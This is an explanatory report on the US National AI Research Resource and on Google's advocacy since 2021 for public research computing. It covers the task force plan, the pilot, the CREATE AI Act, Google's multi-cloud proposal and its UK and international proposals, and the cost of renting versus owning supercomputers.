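# Google's support for the National AI Research Resource and public computing for AI research

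## What the National AI Research Resource is and how it came about

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers and educators computing power, data, models and training for AI work. It is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research at American universities. A trial version began in January 2024, and the NSF is now turning it into a lasting service. Google has backed NAIRR since at least 2021. It has urged the government to build and fund the programme, one of its executives sat on the task force that designed it, and the company contributes software and data to the trial.

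### Compute, and who has it

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months. A university researcher who needs compute can buy chips, ask for time on a shared supercomputer, or rent it over the internet from a commercial cloud provider such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

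Few academics can get much computing power by any of these routes. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents reported no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough to adapt a small model or examine one that someone else has trained, but not to train anything close to a leading model.

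The gap has widened because companies expect AI to earn them money and build computing capacity accordingly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the private sector held 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. Universities hold less than the remaining 20%, because the public share includes government laboratories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025, one from academia and five from the two together. The list is hand-picked and misses many small academic models, but a fuller one would be unlikely to change industry's lead.

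### From a "research cloud" to a task force

The call for a government remedy came from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2019 the institute persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress, but it held the letter back when the pandemic arrived. The institute's co-directors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, made the case on their own in March 2020, in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020).

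Etchemendy and Li argued that federally funded university research had produced the laser, the internet and GPS, and had given rise to AI itself. But advanced AI work now needed large amounts of compute and data. Only a handful of companies could afford the compute, and industry and government controlled most of the data, so academics were dropping out of the work their predecessors had begun. As an example of the cost, they cited the nearly $1.5 million that Google had spent on compute to train a single chatbot, Meena. They asked for a task force drawn from universities, government and industry to set up a "National Research Cloud", which would offer academics affordable computing, secure access to government datasets and expert help. The computing they wanted would now be called public compute, meaning computing power that a government pays for and opens to researchers, whether it owns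 or rents the machines.

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered the creation of a task force to judge whether building a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a roadmap for it. The law defined NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students computing resources, AI-ready public datasets housed in the same place, educational tools, and user support.

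Congress also specified that the task force would have twelve technical experts: four from government, four from universities and four from private organisations, with the heads of NSF and the White House science office, or their deputies, as co-chairs. NSF's published membership list includes Li and Andrew Moore, then a vice president at Google Cloud. It also includes Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Five years later, those two institutions won the job of running NAIRR.

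The NAIRR Task Force began work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. It published its conclusions in January 2023 in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*. The task force proposed a federation instead of one national machine. A single agency would house the programme, and an independent "Operating Entity" would run the website, training and user support. Many "resource providers", chosen through federal funding competitions, would supply the computing, which could include both supercomputers and commercial clouds.

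They put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, about $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation.

The task force based its $2.25 billion total on past spending and demand. It started with one agency's spending on advanced computing from fiscal 2016 to 2021, adjusted for researchers' requests for more computing time than was available, and concluded that over $1 billion would have met the need. That sum would have served about 19,000 users on some 2,300 projects, at about $53 million per 1,000 users. The task force then added data, software and training, and assumed that the field would keep growing quickly. Because computers age, it planned a new $750 million round of machines and services every two years, each lasting six years. Three such rounds make up the total.

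In calculating this sum, the task force assumed that an average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of the existing supercomputers. It also wanted NAIRR to be able to train resource-intensive models, but the calculation is based on many medium-sized projects. Allen and Taufer report that the training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, so the same budget would probably leave academics further from the frontier now than the task force expected.

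### The pilot

The task force wanted Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR in 2023. It also outlined a smaller pilot to start in parallel, and only the pilot went ahead. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch one. NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, including Google, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. The partnership has since grown to 13 other agencies and 28 outside partners, by NSF's count.

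Agencies contribute resources they already have. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and NASA offered datasets and tutorials. The companies make in-kind contributions, giving services, software, data or staff time instead of money.

Researchers and educators based in the United States apply through the pilot's online portal, which lists the available computing, datasets and models. The pilot then allocates resources to the projects it accepts. At first, applicants could request only an initial set of resources, but a wider call in spring 2024 opened the full range that the partners had contributed. NSF began with research on safe and trustworthy AI and with uses of AI in healthcare, the environment and infrastructure.

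The pilot has four parts. NAIRR Research, which NSF launched as NAIRR Open, is the general route to computing and other resources, and is the part mostly described above. NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, provides protected computing environments for projects that need sensitive data, such as medical records. NAIRR Data and Models (originally NAIRR Software) aims to make datasets, models and tools from different providers work together, which is difficult in a federation because a project may have its data in one place and its computing time in another. NAIRR Classroom gives teachers and students training and resources for courses.

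By mid-2025, 18 months after it began, the pilot had reached over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states, according to NSF. In September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects, plus thousands of students and others. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states for the first two and a half years. The last two figures may be consistent, because an educator who uses the pilot's resources to teach a course would not count as a research project. By either figure, use has about doubled in a year, but it is still well below the 2,300 projects on which the task force based its budget.

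A presence in every state also does not mean an even spread. Allen and Taufer point out that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the pilot and describe the system that NAIRR builds on. Whether NAIRR has changed the pattern is an open question.

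### The Operations Center

Axios (2024) reported that NSF planned the pilot to last two years, so it would have ended in January 2026. It continued past that date, under a different administration from the one that started it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a lean, lasting body to run NAIRR, and that September NSF invited bids for a NAIRR Operations Center. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the work, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The award is $35 million over five years.

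None of that money will buy computing for researchers. In its call for bids, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the agency ruled out spending the award on acquiring or operating the hardware that researchers use, although the Center may run some supporting equipment. NSF also barred the Center from doing research projects of its own and from holding the competitions that select and fund resources. What the award does pay for is coordination:

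- building a single national portal, on software that the Texas centre already uses for other research systems
- helping and training users
- working with the agencies, universities and companies that supply resources
- setting up a forum in which users can report what they need
- taking over functions from the pilot, which separate NSF-funded teams still carry out

NSF will review the Center after 24 months and may renew it for a further five years.

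The award averages $7 million a year, against the roughly $60 million a year that the task force wanted for its Operating Entity. The two sums cover somewhat different work, because those separate teams still perform part of it. The larger difference is that the task force meant about 85% of its budget to pay for the resources themselves, and the Operations Center award has no equivalent funding. The machines have to come from other federal budgets or from the partners' gifts. Stanzione, who still heads the Texas centre, expects a large NSF computing facility led by the centre to supply NAIRR users who need to work at scale. NSF has also started a separate $100 million programme of regional AI infrastructure hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF wants the Operations Center to coordinate with these hubs, but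 they have their own purposes and local partners.

### The CREATE AI Act

NAIRR has so far operated without a law establishing it. Congress commissioned the plan in 2020, but the programme itself depends on NSF's general powers and the goodwill of successive administrations. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. Google has endorsed the bill, and so has TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives.

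Congress is considering two versions of the bill, which differ in how firmly they would bind NSF. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced by two Republicans and two Democrats in April 2026, would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year of the bill becoming law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would first require NSF's director to determine that the pilot has succeeded. That finding would be easy to make because NSF has publicly praised the pilot, but a future director could decline to make it.

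The two texts agree on most other points. NAIRR would connect American researchers, educators and students with resources from federal agencies, states and private bodies, including in-kind contributions. NSF could charge fees, provided it kept a free tier. Universities, nonprofits and federal agencies would qualify, but small businesses would need to have already received federal funding unless officials widened eligibility. TechNet's one-line summary of the bill, which promises access for "startups", is therefore broader than the text.

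Unlike the $2.6 billion plan, neither version specifies an amount of funding. Enactment would make the programme harder to abolish but no bigger, because NAIRR's size would still depend on what Congress gives NSF and other agencies each year and on what partners choose to donate.

The House Science Committee approved its version of the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. That vote was still the latest action on the bill in early September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Unfinished bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version of the act lapsed this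 way after the same committee approved it in September 2024, and its supporters had to introduce the bill again the following March.

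## What Google has asked governments to build and fund

Neither version of the CREATE AI Act specifies how much NAIRR should cost, but in October 2021 Google suggested at least $500 million a year in federal money. The figure appears in Google's response to the NAIRR Task Force's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), which is the company's most detailed account of what it wants governments to build. Google's later papers keep the main idea but omit most of the specifics.

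### Rented clouds instead of a government one

Google asked the government to make NAIRR a common platform through which researchers could use several companies' clouds, a design known as multi-cloud, rather than build its own computing platform. Google argued that building one from nothing would take a huge investment of money and expertise, and that the result would still lack the advantages existing providers get from their size, such as stronger security and more efficient use of energy. It also said the government could negotiate lower rates and in-kind contributions from the providers. Google gave no figures comparing the cost of renting with the cost of building.

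Renting from several companies can make it hard to move software between clouds. Software written for one company's cloud often depends on that company's tools, so part of it may have to be rewritten to run elsewhere. Google's solution was to use containers, which package a program with the supporting software it needs so that it runs on any cloud or on a university's own machines. Google wanted NAIRR to manage these containers with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse.

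Google said this choice would let universities keep using the machines and cloud contracts they already had. It also said researchers could pick the best tools from each provider without learning the quirks of each system, and other teams could repeat an experiment more easily because they could run the same package.

Containers alone would not be enough, because some AI services, such as those that explain a model's outputs, have to work directly with the programming framework a researcher used to build the model. Google therefore asked NAIRR to support several frameworks, including Google's TensorFlow and JAX and their main rival, PyTorch. It also asked NAIRR to set a common specification for containers.

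The design suited Google, which sells cloud computing and recommended several of its own products to the task force, including Vertex AI for building models and Assured Workloads for meeting government security rules. Portability makes it easier for customers to leave Google, but also to leave Amazon and Microsoft, which have larger cloud businesses. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, also favoured the kind of computing it sells. It told the same task force to build on existing national laboratories and computing centres wherever possible.

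Google was open to having NAIRR run by a new federally funded research centre, a public-private partnership or a single agency, provided that a council of federal agencies oversaw the work.

### Who would get access, and at what price

Google proposed two levels of review. Most users would apply for basic access and go through a light check. Anyone who wanted more than a set amount of compute would go through a full merit review, so that the largest allocations went to the work most likely to add to public knowledge. Google left the task force to set that limit. Reviewers would consider the quality of the science and the team, the project's ethics plan and carbon footprint, and whether the applicant came from an underrepresented institution, region or field.

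Under Google's proposal, businesses could use the same resources as academics, but at a higher price. The government would subsidise academic and government users. Anyone who did not plan to publish their results would lose priority and pay the full cost. Google's version of NAIRR was therefore more open to companies than the one in the CREATE AI Act.

Google also acknowledged that researchers can find commercial clouds hard to use. CloudBank and STRIDES, two federal programmes that already helped researchers use them, had found that many did not know how to get access, how to budget, or how cloud credits worked. (Cloud credits are prepaid allowances that can be spent only on one company's services.) Google wanted NAIRR to include training in all three.

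### Data Commons in every cloud

When the task force asked which services NAIRR should prioritize, Google first recommended that it give researchers better access to government datasets through Data Commons. This Google database merges public statistics from many sources into one format.

Google illustrated the problem with the example of a researcher who wants a county's population, violent crime rate and unemployment rate. Those figures come from the Census Bureau, the FBI and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researcher has to find each dataset, clean it, and match up the agencies' different labels for places and categories. Other teams then repeat the same work, and small differences in how they do it can make their results hard to reproduce. Data Commons does the matching once and lets everyone query the combined data.

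Google asked NAIRR to keep a copy of Data Commons in every cloud it used, and offered to supply and update the database as an in-kind contribution. Researchers without a compute allocation would also be able to use it. The offer would have been most useful to people who study places and populations, and less useful to those training language models or analysing medical scans, who need large collections of text or images rather than merged statistics.

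### What $500 million a year would buy

Google suggested reserving a fairly small share of NAIRR's compute, "e.g., 30%", for cutting-edge, large-scale research and giving the rest to small and medium-sized projects. It estimated that this split would support a handful of large projects a year and thousands of smaller ones.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Google's own, shows what that could mean. Suppose that the whole $500 million went on compute:

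| | Share of budget | Number of projects | Amount for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | $150 million (30%) | 5 | $30 million |
| Small projects | $350 million (70%) | 2,000 | $175,000 |

Google defined large projects as those that need at least one exaflop of compute, which presumably means a billion billion calculations per second. In 2021, that took about 3,200 Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated top speed. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, $30 million would rent that many chips for about four months. That $30 million is also 20 times what Google reportedly spent on compute to train its Meena chatbot, so a large NAIRR project could have trained a substantial model by the standards of the time.

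At the same price, $175,000 would pay for six or seven chips running all year, somewhat more than the four or so GPUs that a typical academic AI researcher could use at once in 2024. Google's plan would therefore have been a useful improvement for most users, but it would not have let them do a new kind of research.

Each project would get less, because NAIRR would also have to pay for staff, training and data. The task force later set aside about 15% of its budget for such costs and outside evaluation. With the same deduction, the large projects would get about $26 million each and the small ones about $150,000.

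The task force's final plan proposed a budget close to Google's, at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. But the task force wanted a federation that could include publicly funded supercomputers as well as commercial clouds. Google wanted commercial clouds to provide the programme's own computing, though it would have let researchers connect their existing machines to NAIRR.

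### Google's support in Washington since 2021

Andrew Moore of Google Cloud also held one of the private-sector seats on the task force that received Google's proposal, so he was helping to design a programme that might buy services from his employer. But he was one of twelve members, and the task force did not adopt Google's central request for a platform made up of commercial clouds.

Google continued to endorse NAIRR after the task force finished, but only in passing and without saying how much funding it should get. In *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, a two-page paper from 2024, Google asked policymakers to strengthen NAIRR and pass the CREATE AI Act. The request is part of one bullet point in a list that also covers copyright, job training and the use of AI by small businesses.

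In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (June 2024), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, endorsed five bills that a group of senators had mentioned in their AI policy plan. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* names two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which concerns AI standards and American leadership, and the AI Grand Challenges Act, which would set up competitions to solve scientific problems. The two-page agenda is clearer evidence of Google's support for NAIRR than Walker's endorsement, because it names both the programme and the bill.

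Google made a fuller argument in *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (February 2025). It called NAIRR a valuable model for other countries and noted that the pilot needed more funding to reach its potential. By then, the company was more concerned with scientists who use AI than with researchers who study AI itself. It argued that most scientists will never need to train a large model, but do need enough compute to adapt existing models, run simulations, or train small models on specialised data.

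Google proposed national "AI for science" resource centres. They would invite scientists to apply for computing time, pay for new datasets where none exist, and teach scientists with no AI background how to use the tools. Google no longer insisted on commercial clouds, and suggested that the centres could include clusters of high-performance computers. It still wanted governments to encourage cloud providers to make data and software portable, so that researchers would depend less on one company and an outage at one provider would do less damage.

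The same month, the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Google's March reply, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), did not mention NAIRR. Google asked for "streamlined access to computational resources for researchers" and for more partnerships between companies and the national laboratories, which are large federal research centres, many of them part of the Department of Energy. In a short summary of its comments, Google treated the two requests as one, writing that scientists' need for compute "means forging new advanced partnerships with national labs".

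A partnership with a national laboratory mainly benefits the laboratory's own scientists and their collaborators, while NAIRR is also meant for researchers and students at universities that have no such connection. Google cited its February paper, which praises NAIRR, in a footnote, so the omission does not show that it had changed its mind. The administration backed NAIRR in its Action Plan that July without prompting from Google's comments.

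In the same comments, Google estimated that the compute needed to train AI models had historically doubled every six months. But it did not update the $500 million budget it had proposed in 2021, and asked only for "continued funding" for AI research.

Since then, Google's main offers to federal scientists have gone through the Department of Energy. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, which pay for use of its models, to researchers in the Genesis Mission. This White House programme aims to double the pace of American science within a decade. Google Cloud has also promoted its Gemini for Government service as a way to link data and equipment across the national laboratories.

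Google gave NAIRR little or no attention in its 2026 policy statements. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposes an industry-funded regulator for the most advanced AI models and discusses jobs, children's safety and energy, but does not mention NAIRR or public compute for researchers. In *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*, published the same month, Anne Wall, who leads Google's work with the federal government, brought the number of workforce-related bills the company had endorsed to 24. The CREATE AI Act is not among them, although it may have fallen outside the list's subject.

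*Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, the April 2026 announcement of the Senate bill from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, also does not list Google among the bill's supporters. The list includes trade associations, individual companies and a university, so a company's absence is weak evidence about its views. Google has not opposed the bill in any of these papers. It is most likely absent because NAIRR has become a lower priority for the company.

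Congress has moved away from the funding that Google recommended. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*, the House bill would rely on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new federal appropriations. Company donations, which supplemented a large public budget in Google's 2021 plan, would become one of the main sources of support.

### A shared resource for many countries

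Google has also proposed sharing compute across borders. In *The AI Opportunity Agenda* (November 2023), it urged governments to set up a Global Resource for AI Research. Walker (2023), in *An opportunity agenda for AI*, described this as similar to NAIRR "but on a bigger scale".

The new body would offer compute, data and software to academics, startups and small and medium-sized businesses. It would also help countries at different stages of development train their own AI researchers and programmers. Google argued that national programmes mostly help the countries that can afford them, and that without a shared resource, AI research would remain concentrated in the richest places.

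Google cited an AI research institute in Sofia, Bulgaria, as a model. It had helped launch the institute by investing in cloud infrastructure, and the institute worked with Swiss technical universities to attract leading researchers. The example shows that a company and several universities can build up research in a country with fewer resources, but not how dozens of governments would share the cost of a global service or divide its computing time. Google did not address either question in its proposal or suggest a budget or host.

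The United Nations later made a similar recommendation, for a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries develop expertise. In its February 2025 science framework, Google cited both recommendations and proposed a more modest international centre that would help national centres coordinate their needs and learn from each other.

Google has since adapted that framework for individual countries. *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI in Australia* asks Australia to support shared resource centres. *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI in Japan* (2025) suggests that Japan pool compute and data with "like-minded partners", building on an agreement that Japan and the United States signed in April 2024.

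Japan was already doing much of what Google recommended. A law passed in 2025 requires the government to promote shared access to computing power and datasets. A national research institute runs a large computing system for universities, companies and public bodies, and Japan also has the publicly funded Fugaku supercomputer. Google praised these systems, although it had advised the United States against building this kind of public computing in 2021. Japan's economy ministry has also partnered with Google to give startups and research institutions subsidised access to Google's supercomputers. This is closer to Google's original plan for NAIRR, because it lowers the price of using a company's machines.

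### A research cloud for the United Kingdom

Google's most persistent request outside the United States has been to the British government, for a UK Research Cloud. The company developed the idea in 2020 and set it out publicly in 2023, in Google Cloud's *A policy agenda for building a UK Research Cloud*. The government had just announced a pilot of a "data research cloud", and Google wanted the government to go further.

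The proposal closely resembles the company's plan for NAIRR, and Google cited its seat on the American task force in support. A national consortium of universities, companies and government bodies would give researchers a single secure place to find AI tools, compute and datasets. Google wanted to build it on "public cloud", which means a commercial cloud that any customer can rent, not one that the public owns.

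Google again argued mainly that if the research cloud held one copy of each important dataset, universities would not have to store their own, and researchers in different institutions could work on the same version. Confidential data would remain under restricted access. Companies such as Google could also share their datasets and language models with researchers through the service. Google named no budget and did not say how the consortium would choose between competing cloud providers.

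The company tried again after Labour won the 2024 election. Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* recommended a National Research Cloud to strengthen the new government's planned National Data Library, a collection of public datasets for researchers and businesses. Debbie Weinstein, who runs Google in the UK and Ireland, said the cloud would help the country develop "a comprehensive compute strategy", according to ITPro's *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential*.

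The UK government expanded public compute, but not in the way Google had proposed. In January 2025 it announced plans to increase the capacity of its AI Research Resource at least 20-fold by 2030. That programme, the British counterpart of NAIRR, began with publicly funded supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The *UK Compute Roadmap*, which the government published that July, describes compute as a source of "sovereign capability", meaning that the country should control some of it rather than only buy it from others.

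Under the UK Government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the two sides also agreed to work together on scientific discovery and to explore a version of Gemini for government departments.

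## Whether public research computing should be rented or owned

The NAIRR Task Force received many proposals in autumn 2021. Google proposed that the government rent computing from several companies. Other respondents wanted the government to own the machines, or to own some and rent the rest. Two research groups wanted it to drop the idea of shared computing altogether.

### The case against a shared resource

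The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study the social effects of technology, objected to NAIRR itself. They expected the government to license computing from the few companies that already dominated AI, because nobody else could supply enough of it in the short or medium term. Public money would then help those companies expand, and researchers would come to depend on the companies' software, which shapes how they do their work. The programme was meant to spread power over AI, but the two organisations expected it to concentrate that power and make the companies harder to regulate.

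The two groups supported this forecast by citing NAIRR's own advocates. John Etchemendy, who helped start the campaign for a research cloud, had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. A national commission on AI, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also wanted to avoid the start-up costs of a government data centre.

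Their alternative was not a publicly owned machine. They asked the task force to recommend against shared infrastructure and to consider other uses for the money:

- scholarships for underrepresented students
- research on how AI affects society, and fellowships to bring those researchers into federal agencies
- public forums where the communities that AI harms most could influence its design

They pointed out that lawyers, historians and anthropologists had made major contributions to the study of AI without needing large computers. But their plan offered little to a computer scientist who wants to train a model or examine its inner workings without a company's help.

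Stanford HAI (2025) shared the worry about concentration but reached the opposite conclusion, asking for full funding of NAIRR to keep AI development from falling into the hands of a few dominant corporations. Which side is right depends largely on who supplies the computing, and the 2021 forecast about that was too strong. The pilot has used federal supercomputers from the start, and two university centres won the contract to run the NAIRR Operations Center. The point about software has held up better, because researchers mostly use programming frameworks that Meta and Google created, even on a public machine.

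### Owning, renting and mixing

The arguments for public ownership are cost and control. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford University blueprint (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), cites Compute Canada, which ran that country's shared academic supercomputers. In 2016 Compute Canada found that commercial clouds would cost four to ten times as much as owning and operating its own machines, and 40 times as much for long-term data storage.

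Cloud services can be expensive for research because cloud companies design them for businesses, which pay for systems that almost never fail. Researchers can usually tolerate an outage or a queue. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why clouds tend to be "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research. An owner also controls how the machine operates and does not have to worry that a cloud company will suddenly withdraw a feature that research software needs.

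Supporters of renting emphasise convenience and familiarity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Comments* urged NAIRR to use commercially available computing because researchers already knew how to use it. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, wants the government to fund NAIRR fully and spend the money on private-sector resources instead of government-run centres.

NetChoice also wants federal grant rules to treat cloud costs like equipment costs. Universities usually add an overhead charge when they spend grant money on services, but not when they buy equipment, so the rules can make renting look more expensive than it is.

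The *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland* (2024), a court filing by NetChoice's general counsel, lists Google as a member of the group. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) includes NetChoice and the Chamber of Commerce among the groups that receive the largest contributions from its US policy team. But members do not necessarily agree with everything a trade group asks for. NetChoice's position is closer to what Google wanted in 2021 than to Google's February 2025 paper, which accepted that national centres might include their own high-performance computers.

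Ho and colleagues recommended combining renting and owning. The government could start quickly by paying for researchers' use of commercial clouds through an expanded CloudBank programme. Meanwhile it would test a publicly owned system and use the results to decide which model to expand. They wanted the test because nobody had shown that a public system on this scale could be as easy to use as a commercial cloud.

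Hewlett Packard Enterprise also favoured a mixture, but put public machines at the centre. It argued that extending the national laboratories and NSF's computing centres would be much cheaper than starting new ones, and would use staff with decades of experience. Cloud services would supplement the public machines, for instance by serving beginners who had only their own laptops.

### What each option costs

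Ho and colleagues compared the cost of owning Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with the cost of renting similar hardware from Amazon for five years. Each option had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Summit's cost came from the government's original tender, which allowed up to $155 million for construction and about $15 million each for engineering and maintenance. With interest, the total was about $192 million. The researchers priced Amazon's hardware at the cheapest long-term rate, less a 10% discount that one major university had negotiated.

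If the chips ran constantly, renting from Amazon would cost about $1.4 billion, 7.5 times as much as Summit. The government would need an 88% discount to make the costs equal.

Idle time narrows the gap, because an owner pays for a machine whether or not anyone uses it. Ho and colleagues therefore tested a second case, in which every chip ran for only 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, or a quarter of the time. Amazon would still cost 2.8 times as much. By extension, Summit would have to be idle about 90% of the time before renting became cheaper.

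The comparison is less reliable on running costs. It covers maintenance, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out other expenses, which would include staff and electricity. They also report that Oak Ridge's computing facility requested $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems. How much of that to count against Summit is unclear, but a rough calculation shows why it matters:

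| Share of the $225 million a year counted against Summit | Five-year cost of owning | Cloud cost under constant use | Cloud cost under uneven use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | 7.5 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| One quarter | $473 million | 3 times as much | 1.1 times as much |
| All | $1.3 billion | 1.1 times as much | 0.4 times as much |

The last row overstates Summit's cost compared with renting, because the facility had other machines to run and cloud users need support staff too. Owning a busy machine therefore still looks cheaper. But if a machine is idle for three-quarters of the week, renting could cost about the same or less.

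Public research machines are usually busy. Stanzione (2026) reported in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* that the Texas Advanced Computing Center's systems are in use almost 100% of the time. Users submit a new job to its four largest systems every 7.5 seconds on average. Such heavy use is expected when researchers pay nothing and demand exceeds supply. A queue keeps the machines full, which lowers the cost of each hour but makes researchers wait. Stanzione estimated that replacing the centre with commercial clouds would cost $400 million to $500 million, though he runs the centre and so has an interest in that figure.

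Studies of individual universities also favour owning. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of Purdue University's shared computers, which found that renting would cost 2.7 times as much from Amazon, 3.2 times as much from Microsoft and 5.5 times as much from Google. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) reports that American universities and research centres usually choose cloud computing for reasons other than saving money.

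Newer prices make the answer less certain. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI system for scientific research, reports that in September 2026 renting one Nvidia H100 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist cloud companies such as RunPod, and about $7 to $11 from Amazon and Microsoft. The H100 is much faster than the V100.

Suppose that an H100 and its share of the server and network cost $40,000, and that power, space and staff cost another $40,000 over five years. Owning the chip would then cost about $1.80 for every hour of the five years. That would be cheaper than renting at $7 an hour if the chip were busy just over a quarter of the time, but cheaper than renting at $2 an hour only if it were busy more than 90% of the time.

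The choice of cloud provider may therefore matter as much as the choice between renting and owning. Ho and colleagues compared Summit only with Amazon, so their result does not apply to the cheapest specialist companies. But those companies' advertised prices for one chip do not show what they would charge for thousands of chips that work together.

Advertised prices can mislead in other ways too. *Value Delivered*, the University of Chicago's estimate of what its own computing cluster is worth, notes that a large customer would negotiate discounts or use cheaper spare capacity. But it also says that most of a typical cloud bill for research is charges for moving data, which a comparison of chip prices leaves out.

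### Dependence on the cloud companies

Google's answer to the fear of lock-in was to package research software in containers, so that users could move it between companies' clouds. This can also save money, because researchers can choose a cheaper service. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) tested the same scientific programs on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. For one program running on ordinary processors, the total bill ranged from $138 on one of Microsoft's services to $592 on one of Google's. But moving was not always easy, and the study's researchers could not run their GPU experiments on one of Amazon's services.

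Containers do not make data easier to move. A researcher with a large collection of medical scans may find the scans too slow or expensive to transfer, even if the software would run anywhere. Google's offer to put Data Commons in every cloud would not help with data of this kind.

Specialised chips create another form of dependence. Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that some cloud companies design AI chips that they do not sell, so researchers can use those chips only through the companies' cloud services. Google's TPUs were an example in 2021. Google asked NAIRR to support several programming frameworks, which makes it easier to switch chips. Researchers may still have to rework software tuned for one type of chip.

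Multi-cloud lets a government switch from Google to Amazon, but it is still renting from a large cloud company. This was AI Now's objection, and it is the largest gap in Google's answer. Renting also leaves the government exposed to budget cuts, because it loses access to the computers when it stops paying. A publicly owned machine still needs money for power and staff, but the government has already paid for the hardware.

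How serious this is depends on how much cloud providers compete. Ho and colleagues considered the market highly competitive and thought the government could keep prices down by renegotiating every few years. Officials have been less confident, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) cites inquiries into the market by authorities in the United States, Britain and France.

Public ownership lets the public decide who uses a computer, but it does not bring full independence from suppliers. As Ho and colleagues point out, the government would still buy its hardware from a concentrated industry and would probably hire a large technology company to build the system. Horizon, the new NSF supercomputer that the Texas centre runs, is in a commercial data centre owned by Sabey, according to TACC (2024).

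### Speed and access to new chips

Renting is faster to start because the machines already exist. Users can also rent many chips for a short project and stop paying when it ends. Cloud companies add new hardware continually, while the owner of a supercomputer usually keeps the same chips for years. Ho and colleagues estimated that a new public system would take about two years to build, not counting the time needed to choose a contractor. Once built, Energy Department machines typically ran for about seven years.

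Horizon shows what the slower route can deliver. The Texas centre announced Horizon's location in August 2024, and Strategic Partnerships' *Horizon supercomputer strengthens Texas' advanced computing role* (2026) reported that early operations had begun by July 2026. According to Schopf (2026), the design has 28 racks of 144 GPUs each, or about 4,000 GPUs. The Texas centre expected it to be more than 100 times as powerful for AI as Frontera, the system it replaces.

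Renting does not guarantee new chips either. When chips are scarce, a cloud company may have none available, and Ho and colleagues warned that a programme as large as NAIRR would require companies to build more capacity. Public centres face the same shortage when they buy chips. Stanzione told The Daily Texan (*NSF awards university nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project*, 2026) that his centre now buys the same components as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which spend far more.

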